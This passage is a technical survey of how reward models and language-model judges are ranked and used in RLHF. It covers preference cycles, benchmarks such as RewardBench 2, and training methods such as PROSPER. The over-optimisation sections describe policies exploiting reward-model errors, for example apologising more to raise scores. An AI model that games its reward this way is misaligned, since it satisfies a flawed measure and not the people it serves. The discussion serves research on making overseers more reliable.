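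Given these averages, the top model is probably a Condorcet winner, which would mean it belongs to no cycle. Its average of 91.6% against nine rivals means that its win rates add up to 8.24. If two rivals had beaten it, the total would be below 8, even with perfect results against the other seven. At most one rival can therefore have beaten it, and in that case it would need to average about 97% against the other eight.

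The averages leave more room for a cycle further down the table, where the models in fourth, fifth and sixth place could form one without changing any figure. If each pair were compared on only ten items, chance alone could produce a cycle, because two equally good models would split the items 6–4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time. The published rates probably rest on more items than that. Ten items per pair would give each model 90 in total. Winning 82 of them would be 91.1% and winning 83 would be 92.2%, so the published rate of 91.6% would be impossible. The researchers also collected 4,500 labelled items, which would be 100 per pair.

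The ranking was stable. Five items per pair gave nearly the same order as 100, and in five runs with different prompts and language models, most reward models kept the same position or moved by one. Random items gave a much less stable ranking. The stability is good evidence that the order is not an accident of sampling, but it does not rule out a cycle, because a real cycle would also recur from run to run and the Bradley-Terry fit would turn it into the same order each time.

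### The oracle and the Skywork family

Luo and colleagues checked the oracle by asking three natural-language-processing researchers to judge 200 of the selected items. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the researchers' majority verdict 94.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.5% and GLM-4-Plus 93.0%. The three language models agreed with one another on 94.5% to 96.0% of items.

These rates are far higher than the agreement with people that Jahan and colleagues found for judges of long answers. The selected items divided the reward models but were apparently easy for people, so the contest mainly measures how often one reward model makes a clear mistake that the other model avoids. Such mistakes matter for an overseer because a policy in training may learn to exploit them. The contest is less informative about choices between answers of similar quality.

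If the oracle's errors are random, a 5.5% error rate pulls all win rates towards 50% without changing who wins. An observed 91.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 97%. A consistent bias could distort the results more. In one published example, the oracle preferred the more comprehensive of two responses debunking the myth that lemmings jump off cliffs together, while a Skywork model preferred the shorter one. Three researchers are also too few to represent a population with conflicting preferences.

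Half of the ten models come from one developer, Skywork, including three from its V2 series. These three make up a third of the rivals of every model outside the series. If they share a weakness, any rival that exploits it benefits three times, like the candidate that gained from extra copies of B in the section on ranking methods. Models from different developers can also share a base model. The top two both start from Gemma 2 27B, and three others start from Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, even after separating the reward models by training data.

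Including several models from the same family probably did not decide first place. If the top model beats all nine rivals, a maximal lottery would choose it however many V2 models took part. The order below it is less reliable, and a developer could test it by keeping one model from each family and repeating the fit.

### Why RewardBench 2 gives a different order

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. Five of them are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety and focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic. For each prompt in these five, a reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and succeeds if it scores the correct one highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above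 every wrong one and does not score one right answer much higher than another.

Seven models have both contest and RewardBench 2 scores, and the two rankings disagree on the order of 13 of the 21 pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last in the contest but first on RewardBench 2. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well such a model performs on unfamiliar cases.

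That is possible, but the two tests also measure different things. The contest tests each model on its most extreme disagreements with its rivals, whereas the benchmark uses the same items for every model. The contest's oracle weighs seven qualities, including depth, conciseness and practicality, while most domains of RewardBench 2 test one kind of correctness.

A training experiment suggests that the two standards do not conflict in general. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on the 4,500 items the oracle had labelled and tested it on RewardBench 2. Its score rose by 7.1 points on Ties and 4.5 on Math, but fell by 5.4 on Focus and 1.6 on Safety. They report an overall gain of 3.1 points, although the changes across the six categories average only 1.2.

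### Cycles between domains

The overall scores on RewardBench 2 cannot form a cycle, but counting the domains each model wins can produce one. Of the 21 models in the main results table of Malik and colleagues, six are language-model judges, and three of these form a cycle:

| Judge | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
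| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

Each result is four domains to two:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on factuality, instructions, maths and Ties.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats Claude Opus 4 on instructions, maths, safety and focus.
- Claude Opus 4 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on factuality, safety, focus and Ties.

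The cycle is fragile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads Claude Opus 4 in maths by 0.1 points, which is less than one prompt out of 183. The gap can be this small because judges could get partial credit when they gave several responses the same rating. If Opus had led in maths, the two would have tied at three domains each. Opus's lead over Gemini on safety is also small, at about six prompts out of 450.

Averaging the domain scores removes the cycle, but the order depends on the weights. RewardBench 2 counts all six domains equally, so each of the 102 Ties prompts has almost five times the influence of each of the 495 Focus prompts. With these weights, Gemini ranks first of the three. If every prompt counts equally, Opus averages 81.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6 and Gemini 80.4, so Gemini ranks last.

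The 21 models form 1,330 groups of three, and only four are cyclic. All four include Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without it, the table contains no cycle of any length, so the 15 models that are not judges form no cycles. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats each of the others on a majority of the domains where their scores differ, so a developer picking the winner by this count would not have to resolve a cycle.

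This result depends on the choice of domains. Ties uses a different scoring rule, so a developer interested in plain accuracy might leave it out. Several cycles then appear among the reward models, including this one:

| Reward model | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 74.5 |
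| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 74.0 |

Three reward models form a cycle when each pair is compared by the number of domains won out of five. INF-ORM beats the first Skywork model on factuality, instructions and safety. The first Skywork model beats its successor, v0.2, on instructions, maths and focus, and v0.2 beats INF-ORM on factuality, safety and focus. Adding the sixth domain, Ties, breaks the cycle because INF-ORM then draws level with v0.2 at three domains each. When all six domains count, about a quarter of the 210 pairs in the full table are level, which leaves fewer opportunities for a cycle.

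These three models' averages differ by only half a point, and two of the domain results depend on about two prompts each, so a new set of prompts might well remove the cycle. The item-by-item results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* cover 188 models, so a developer could resample the prompts and see how often a cycle appears.

### RankJudge

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges by matching them against test items rather than each other. Each item consisted of two conversations based on the same documents, one of which had a deliberate flaw in a single turn. A judge beat the item only if it correctly identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types of flaw the turn contained. Otherwise the item beat the judge.

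A Bradley-Terry fit gave every judge and every item a strength on the same scale. All the judges faced all the items, so the fit cannot hide a cycle among them. These are some of the ratings, with 95% intervals:

| Judge | Overall | Machine learning | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 ± 80 | 1992 ± 156 | 1910 ± 131 | 1933 ± 129 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 ± 65 | 1854 ± 109 | 1852 ± 119 | 1850 ± 107 |
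| Gemini 3 Flash | 1724 ± 49 | 1665 ± 81 | 1759 ± 93 | 1713 ± 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1713 ± 54 | 1743 ± 99 | 1732 ± 93 | 1634 ± 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 ± 49 | 1755 ± 88 | 1707 ± 90 | 1624 ± 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1631 ± 54 | 1581 ± 90 | 1617 ± 83 | 1653 ± 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 ± 43 | 1523 ± 75 | 1587 ± 82 | 1395 ± 71 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 762 ± 45 | 734 ± 73 | 812 ± 81 | 697 ± 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 92 points, so its odds of getting any given item right are 1.7 times as high. The next three judges are within 18 points of one another, much less than the width of their intervals, so their order is uncertain.

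Some judges rank differently across domains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is third in machine learning, but Gemini 3 Flash is third in the other two. GPT-5.4 is tenth in machine learning and fifth in finance. But in all 210 pairs, the judge with the higher overall rating also leads in more domains, so no three judges form a cycle when each pair is decided by majority of domains.

Changing the model that wrote the items altered the judges' ranking more than changing the domain did. GPT-5.5 had written and checked the original conversations. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, Opus rose from 11th to third and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979, and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained first. Developers should be wary of ranking a judge on items that the judge wrote.

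The form of the question also affected the order. When judges graded each conversation separately from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.809. A good judge for pairwise comparisons may therefore be a worse choice for grading single responses.

### JudgeBoard

*JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) had judges decide whether another model's answer to a question was correct, then compared two judges' verdicts on the same answer. A judge won if its verdict matched the known result and its opponent's did not. Wins, losses and draws updated the judges' Elo ratings, with K = 10.

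The order of the leaders varied between categories of maths problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B led Qwen3-32B in algebra, by 1070.8 to 1068.8, and in number theory, by 1110.3 to 1100.6. In counting and probability, Qwen3-32B led by 1091.4 to 1089.3, although both judged 88.9% of answers correctly. Bi and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for these ratings. A lead of two Elo points predicts a win rate of only 50.3%, so the results in algebra and in counting and probability are practically ties.

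Bi and colleagues argue that Elo adds information because it rewards judges for succeeding where others fail. However, if every pair of judges is compared on the same answers, a Bradley-Terry fit must rank the judges by accuracy, and the published ratings sometimes don't follow that order. In number theory, Qwen3-8B judged 63.1% of answers correctly and was rated 958.2, while Mistral 7B judged 53.1% correctly but was rated higher, at 964.2. A cycle cannot explain this reversal, and the more likely causes are the order of the updates or an unequal choice of matches.

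Accuracy can also make a poor judge look better than it is. About half of the answers were correct, so a judge that approved everything would score about 50%. In algebra, Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.6% but caught only 3.2% of the wrong answers. Even Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most accurate judge in algebra, caught only 57%. A developer who needs an overseer to catch mistakes should look separately at the share of wrong answers it catches.

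## Training experiments with imperfect and cyclic overseers

A reward model can score higher than another on benchmarks and still train a worse policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the quality of the trained policy as the ultimate test of a reward model. That test requires a separate training run for each candidate, so developers usually rely on benchmark scores. Several studies have done the training and found that these scores often predict the policy's quality poorly.

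When a judge's verdicts are cyclic, every response may lose to some other response. Training then has no best response to aim for and needs a different goal.

### Over-optimisation

RLHF usually adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved since the start of training, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because a reward model may be unreliable for responses unlike those it learned from. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that as training continues, the reward model's scores tend to keep rising, but quality as people would judge it tends to improve only for a while and then often declines. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*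 (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so a policy trained on it could raise its score by apologising more.

Asking people to grade a policy throughout training would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a large "gold" reward model as a substitute for human annotators. The gold model labels the data for training smaller reward models and later grades the policies trained on them. Over-optimisation persisted, though larger reward models and more training data reduced it. Many later experiments use the same method. A gold model that gives each response a single score cannot have cyclic preferences, so these experiments assume that human preferences contain no cycles.

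The same problem can occur without training. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, used a reward model to steer the language model Qwen3-8B as it chose each token. When they gave the reward model more influence, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 rated the steered responses at least as good as the unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward for each token at a low value prevented this.

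### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Over-optimisation comes from errors in the reward model, so a more accurate reward model should be safer, but it may also train the policy more slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this slower training to low reward variance. Reward variance is the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn at random from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, not the distances between them, so an accurate reward model can still have low reward variance.

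Policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for RLHF, make a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average. In the simplest mathematical model, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Without the KL penalty, a response's logit changes at the rate

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward).

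If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same reward, the second factor is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Suppose that a policy gives a good answer half the time and a mediocre one half the time, and almost never produces gibberish:

| Response | Probability | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 50% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Mediocre answer | 50% | 0 | 0 |
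| Gibberish | almost 0% | −1 | 0.5 |

Reward model A ranks all three answers correctly, while B ranks gibberish above the mediocre answer. The logit of the good answer rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 under A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under B, 50 times as fast. The reward variance is 0.0001 for A and 0.25 for B. Multiplying A's rewards by 50 would remove both differences, so reward variances are comparable only when the reward models use the same scale. Razin and colleagues rescaled all the reward models in their experiments for this reason.

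"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to gains in true quality as well as in the reward model's score.

A second theorem concerns the simple model with one logit per response. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. Training is slow with the accurate reward model because it gives nearly equal rewards to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate one makes training fast, despite ranking most responses wrongly, because it gives a single excellent response a much higher reward than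 any other.

Accuracy remains useful, because inaccurate reward models are usually more prone to over-optimisation. Razin and colleagues also show that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly. In best-of-N selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, since only the order of the scores affects which response it selects. A developer could therefore have good reason to use one reward model to select responses and another for training.

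To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM as the gold model. They built five reward models from different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own responses and the rest between responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model ranked responses in the same order as the gold model but with smaller gaps between the rewards.

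| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

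The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised true quality, as measured by the gold model, much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training with the gold model. With longer training, quality under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers deliberately designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. The negative correlations therefore don't show that accuracy usually hurts training, and Razin and colleagues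 say the relationship depends on the reward models compared.

### Why the starting policy matters

Reward variance depends on which responses the policy produces, so a reward model that works well for one starting policy may work badly for another. In the invented example, a policy that produces mediocre answers and gibberish equally often would improve quickly under A, whose rewards for the two differ by 1, but would learn to produce gibberish under B.

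Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when neither reward model favours a bad response. In their proof, X and Y are both excellent responses, and one reward model gives a high reward only to X, the other only to Y. Under either model, a policy improves quickly if it already produces the response that model rewards fairly often, and arbitrarily slowly if it almost never does. The starting policies all have the same average quality, so differences in initial quality do not explain the result.

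The researchers then used four public reward models to train policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward models scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench, a benchmark of accuracy. The best reward model for improving true quality depended on the starting policy and was not always the most accurate. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate, had the highest reward variance for every starting policy. Policies trained with it made the largest gains in the scores it gave, but its errors kept them from making the largest gains in true quality.

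The starting policy can also affect the final result, however long training lasts. Under the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / λ).

Wang and colleagues give an example with λ = 1. A policy gives a slanted response to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. A reward model that assigns exactly these values raises the neutral share to only 23%. One that assigns 0 and 3 raises it to 69%, which serves the user better. Both rank the responses correctly, but the exaggerated rewards do more to overcome the starting policy's bias. Exaggerating further would move the policy further from its starting point and increase the risk of over-optimisation.

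Because of this dependence, a developer can also find a cycle by comparing reward models across starting policies. Suppose three reward models rank, from best to worst, as A, B, C for one starting policy, B, C, A for another and C, A, B for a third. Then A beats B for two of the three policies, B beats C for two, and C beats A for two, which is the same cycle as in the votes of Ann, Ben and Cleo. A developer who plans to train only one of these policies can ignore the cycle, because the ranking for that policy has a clear winner.

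### Errors that help training

A sequel, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), classifies a reward model's errors by their effect on training. A wrong reward has little effect if the policy almost never produces the response. It is also usually harmless if it is below the policy's average reward at the start of training, because training then makes the response less likely. The error does matter, however, if the response was one of the best.

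An error in the reward can even help if it keeps the policy from converging on a mediocre response. Suppose the true reward is 1 for an excellent response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else, and the policy produces the excellent response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula for logits, the mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, but the excellent response's logit rises at only 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time. Its reward variance is then close to zero, so training may take very long to shift the policy to a better response.

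A reward model that mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this trap. The average reward falls to −0.98, and only the excellent response scores above it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. Their proof covers a simplified policy that answers one prompt and receives exact gradients.

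By the same mechanism, giving a bad response a middling reward can delay training even if the best response still has the highest reward. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy than the other, giving half credit for satisfying only one of them sometimes led the policy to learn just the easier constraint. Rewarding only fully correct responses could then work better. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked.

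Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a new measure of accuracy that does not penalise a ranking mistake if all the worse responses score below the policy's average reward. It therefore has to be calculated separately for each starting policy. To test it, they trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using ArmoRM as the gold model. The new measure usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

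### Benchmark scores and trained policies

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The method of measuring accuracy had a large effect on how well it predicted performance.

Frick and colleagues replaced the gold model with human voters. They trained copies of one language model on different reward models and entered the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena, where users compared their responses with those of other models. Among the best reward models of 2024, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce policies that performed worse. The benchmark therefore could not have identified the best overseer among them, although a negative correlation among a few leading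 models does not show that raising a benchmark score harms training.

Frick and colleagues used the experiment to design a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 human votes on responses from 20 language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single model, and a program can check every answer. The reward model must therefore separate correct responses from natural mistakes in a similar style, as it would during training. The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of K responses, for values of K from 1 to 32. On a set of coding problems, many reward models made worse choices as K grew, because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrated.

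Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B averaged only 56% accuracy on the checkable answers, against 69% for the leader, Athene-RM-70B, yet it later won Luo and colleagues' contest by a wide margin. That contest used each model's most extreme disagreements with its rivals, whereas here every model had to distinguish similar responses.

Better benchmark design can improve predictions of how well policies will perform. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced RewardMATH, which compares one correct solution with several wrong ones that are similar in other respects. RewardMATH scores had a strong positive correlation with the results of trained or selected policies, while RewardBench scores had only a weak correlation. This evidence concerns mathematics, where correctness is easy to check.

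In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim and colleagues (2025) advise using the degree of over-optimisation as a tool for judging benchmarks, not as the end goal. A reward model that gave every response the same score would never cause over-optimisation, but it would also teach the policy nothing.

Better test results can still accompany better policies. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained reward models to be more robust to changes in the wording of their inputs. When they used these models for alignment, the outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with an ordinary reward model. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, report that their 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 81.0% accuracy on science and technology tasks, compared with 54.8%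 for leading earlier models. Training with their reward models raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. These reward models compare each response with a reference answer, which gives them information that an ordinary reward model lacks.

### Cross-evaluation and cycles between trained policies

When the same reward model guides and grades a policy, a high grade may only mean that the policy has exploited its errors. Wang and colleagues therefore had one reward model guide the choice of tokens and another grade the responses. They compared the unmodified rewards with their own method, which exaggerates the gap between good and bad responses:

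| Guide | Grader | Unmodified rewards | Exaggerated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The improvement held under a different grader in all three cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that it was smallest in the last case because those two reward models disagree most. On ten responses to each of 300 prompts, UltraRM-13B disagreed with Skywork-Qwen on 40% of pairs and with Skywork-Llama on 31%. It chose the same best response as Skywork-Qwen only 20% of the time and as Skywork-Llama only 36% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. But the graders use different scales, and the second case used a different steering method, so the sizes of the gains are hard to compare.

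The table compares two ways of using each guide rather than comparing the guides with each other, so it cannot reveal a cycle among them. A fuller cross-evaluation would need care, because changing the grader from pair to pair can create a cycle. Suppose reward models A, B and C each train a policy, and each model ranks its own policy first. A's ranking is A, B, C; B's is B, C, A; and C's is C, A, B. If each pair is graded by the model not involved in it, to keep the grading neutral, then C scores A's policy above B's, A scores B's above C's, and B scores C's above A's, which is a cycle.

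None of these studies reports a cycle between trained policies. Most could not have found one, because they gave each policy a single average score. In the PROSPER experiments, a judge compared five policies in pairs, but one policy beat the other four and so could not have belonged to a cycle. To look for a cycle, researchers would have to train policies on several reward models from the same starting point, then have the same people or the same pairwise judge compare every pair of policies on the same prompts.

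### Training as a game

A developer can fit a scalar reward to a judge's cyclic verdicts on responses, but the reward will not show the cycle. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge's pairwise comparisons directly. The policy and a rival policy each respond to the same prompt, and the policy's score is the probability that the judge prefers its response. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest possible rival.

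For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, this policy is the maximal lottery over those responses. A language model already samples its responses at random, so it needs no extra mechanism to follow a lottery.

Because the game is symmetric, a developer can train one policy to play both sides. Swamy and colleagues proved in 2024 that this self-play finds the equilibrium efficiently. The policy generates several responses, the judge compares them, and training raises the probability of responses that win more often than average.

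If A, B and C in the running example now stand for three responses that the policy produces equally often, C has the highest win rate against the policy's own responses, at 55%. Training makes C more common, which raises B's win rate because B beats C. Once B is common enough, A has the highest win rate, and then C again. The policy may keep cycling, but with small enough steps its average over the whole run approaches the maximal lottery.

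In practice, developers add a KL penalty to this game too, as Halpern and colleagues describe. Each player pays for moving away from the starting policy, with a number τ setting the price. The modified game has exactly one equilibrium. In the running example, if the starting policy produces the three responses equally often, the equilibrium is:

| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 33% | 35% |
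| 0.1 | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 54% | 33% |
| 0 (maximal lottery) | 14% | 57% | 29% |

With a strong penalty, the rival stays close to an even mixture of the three responses, so C does best for the same reason that it wins the Borda count. B becomes the most common response only when the penalty is small. A developer who uses this method to respect a cycle may therefore get something much closer to a Borda ranking. This does little harm in this example, since the policy at τ = 0.1 still wins 47.7% of the time against C, its strongest opponent.

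Halpern and colleagues cite a further reason to use the method when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model but have different tastes. Distortion is the highest average satisfaction that any policy could achieve, divided by the average that the chosen policy achieves. When annotators' choices depend strongly on quality, the maximal lottery has close to the smallest worst-case distortion of any rule that uses only anonymous pairwise choices. A similar guarantee holds with the KL penalty if the policy is compared only with others that are no further from the starting policy.

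Self-play also requires many pairwise comparisons, and calling a large judge model for each one is slow. The vector-based General Preference Model, which Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes these comparisons with less compute, and its preferences can still be cyclic.

### Several criteria and the Blackwell winner

Judges often use a rubric with several criteria. A developer can combine the criteria into one verdict and use self-play, but combining them can itself create cycles, as in the votes of Ann, Ben and Cleo. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria separate. For each prompt, its judge returns one preference per criterion, and the preferences on any criterion may be cyclic.

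The goal is then a Blackwell winner, the policy with the best guaranteed win rate when an adversary chooses both the rival policy and the criterion. Bhatia and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 but did not develop an algorithm that could train large language models.

Ordinary self-play does not work for this goal because von Neumann's minimax theorem no longer applies. With one criterion, the theorem implies that a policy can guarantee a 50% win rate whether it commits before or after its rival. With several criteria, the order matters. Suppose X always beats Y on accuracy and Y always beats X on brevity. If the rival commits first, the policy can copy it and win 50% on both criteria. If the policy commits first and chooses X with probability p, a rival that always plays X limits its win rate to p/2 on accuracy, and one that always plays Y limits it to (1 − p)/2 on brevity. The best choice,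 p = 1/2, guarantees only 25% on each criterion.

A policy that plays against itself wins 50% on every criterion, so self-play cannot detect this weakness. The theorem needs a payoff that is concave in the policy's probabilities and convex in the rival's. A linear payoff meets both conditions, but the lowest win rate over several criteria is concave, not convex, in the rival's probabilities.

### How PROSPER works

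Searching through every possible rival would be impractical with large language models. An unrestricted rival might also make every policy look bad, even when some were clearly better than others. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the rival for moving away from a reference policy, the language model before training. They call the best policy under this penalty the maximum entropy Blackwell winner, and their algorithm for finding it is PROSPER.

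The penalty makes it possible to write down the strongest rival exactly, so nobody has to train it. It produces each response with probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(−w/β),

where w is the policy's win rate against that response on the chosen criterion and β is the strength of the penalty. Responses that are hard to beat therefore become more common. The policy's score on the criterion is −β times the logarithm of the average of e^(−w/β) over the reference policy's responses. This is a soft version of its lowest win rate. If the policy wins 80% of the time against one equally likely reference response and 40% against another, its score with β = 0.1 is 46.7%. As β grows, the score approaches the ordinary average of 60%.

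For each prompt, PROSPER repeats these steps:

1. It samples responses from the current policy and from the reference policy.
2. The judge compares them on each criterion.
3. The algorithm finds the criterion on which the policy has the lowest score.
4. It rates further responses by their win rates on that criterion, giving more weight to reference responses that the policy finds hard to beat.
5. It adjusts the policy so that the response with the higher rating becomes more likely relative to the other, by an amount that depends on the difference between their ratings.

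The last step is an ordinary regression problem. If the regression is accurate and the reference policy assigns enough probability to good responses, at least one policy produced during training will be close to the best possible one. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training steps, apart from a term for regression error.

Lanctot and colleagues pointed out that Nash averaging can give all its weight to an uninformative task, and concentrating on the weakest criterion carries the same risk. If the judge's verdicts on one checklist item are mostly noise, the policy's win rate on that item will stay near 50%. Once its win rates on all the other items are higher, training will concentrate on the noisy item, from which the policy has least to learn.

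### Splitting a rubric and training on it

The experiments used WildChecklists, a dataset of user prompts, each with its own checklist. The researchers showed the judge, Qwen3-14B, each pair in both orders and averaged five verdicts per comparison to reduce noise.

They first measured how splitting the checklist affected cycles. On 100 prompts, the judge compared responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, giving either one verdict on the whole checklist or a separate verdict on each item. Separate verdicts led to cycles less often and to a Condorcet winner more often, but cycles still occurred and a Condorcet winner was still sometimes missing. With enough responses, cycles were common under both methods, as expected from the larger number of triples.

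The rates for separate verdicts are averages over individual items, so they understate the share of prompts with a cycle on at least one item. If each of five items had an independent 10% chance of a cycle, 41% of prompts would have at least one. Splitting the rubric also requires a way to combine the items, and PROSPER trains on the weakest one.

The main baseline was reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). Its judge scores each response separately on every item, and another language model chooses weights for combining the scores. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER. One used a single overall verdict on the checklist, and the other kept the separate items but replaced the adversarial rival with the fixed reference policy.

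On 500 new prompts, PROSPER's 7-billion-parameter policy won about two thirds of comparisons with the RLCF policy and three quarters of those with the starting model. It also beat both simpler versions. The judge in these comparisons was the one used in training, so they mainly show that PROSPER satisfied that judge. GPT-5-mini provided a more independent check on two benchmarks:

| Policy | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
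|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed rival | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER leads RLCF by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard, but only a small part of that lead can come from handling cycles. The version with a fixed rival already leads RLCF by 5.1 points, and cycles play no role in its ratings on any item because it gives each response one average win rate per item, just as a fixed baseline does. Its lead may come from comparing responses in pairs, since RLCF's judge sees only one response at a time, or from concentrating on the weakest item. The adversarial rival adds the remaining 1.6 points.

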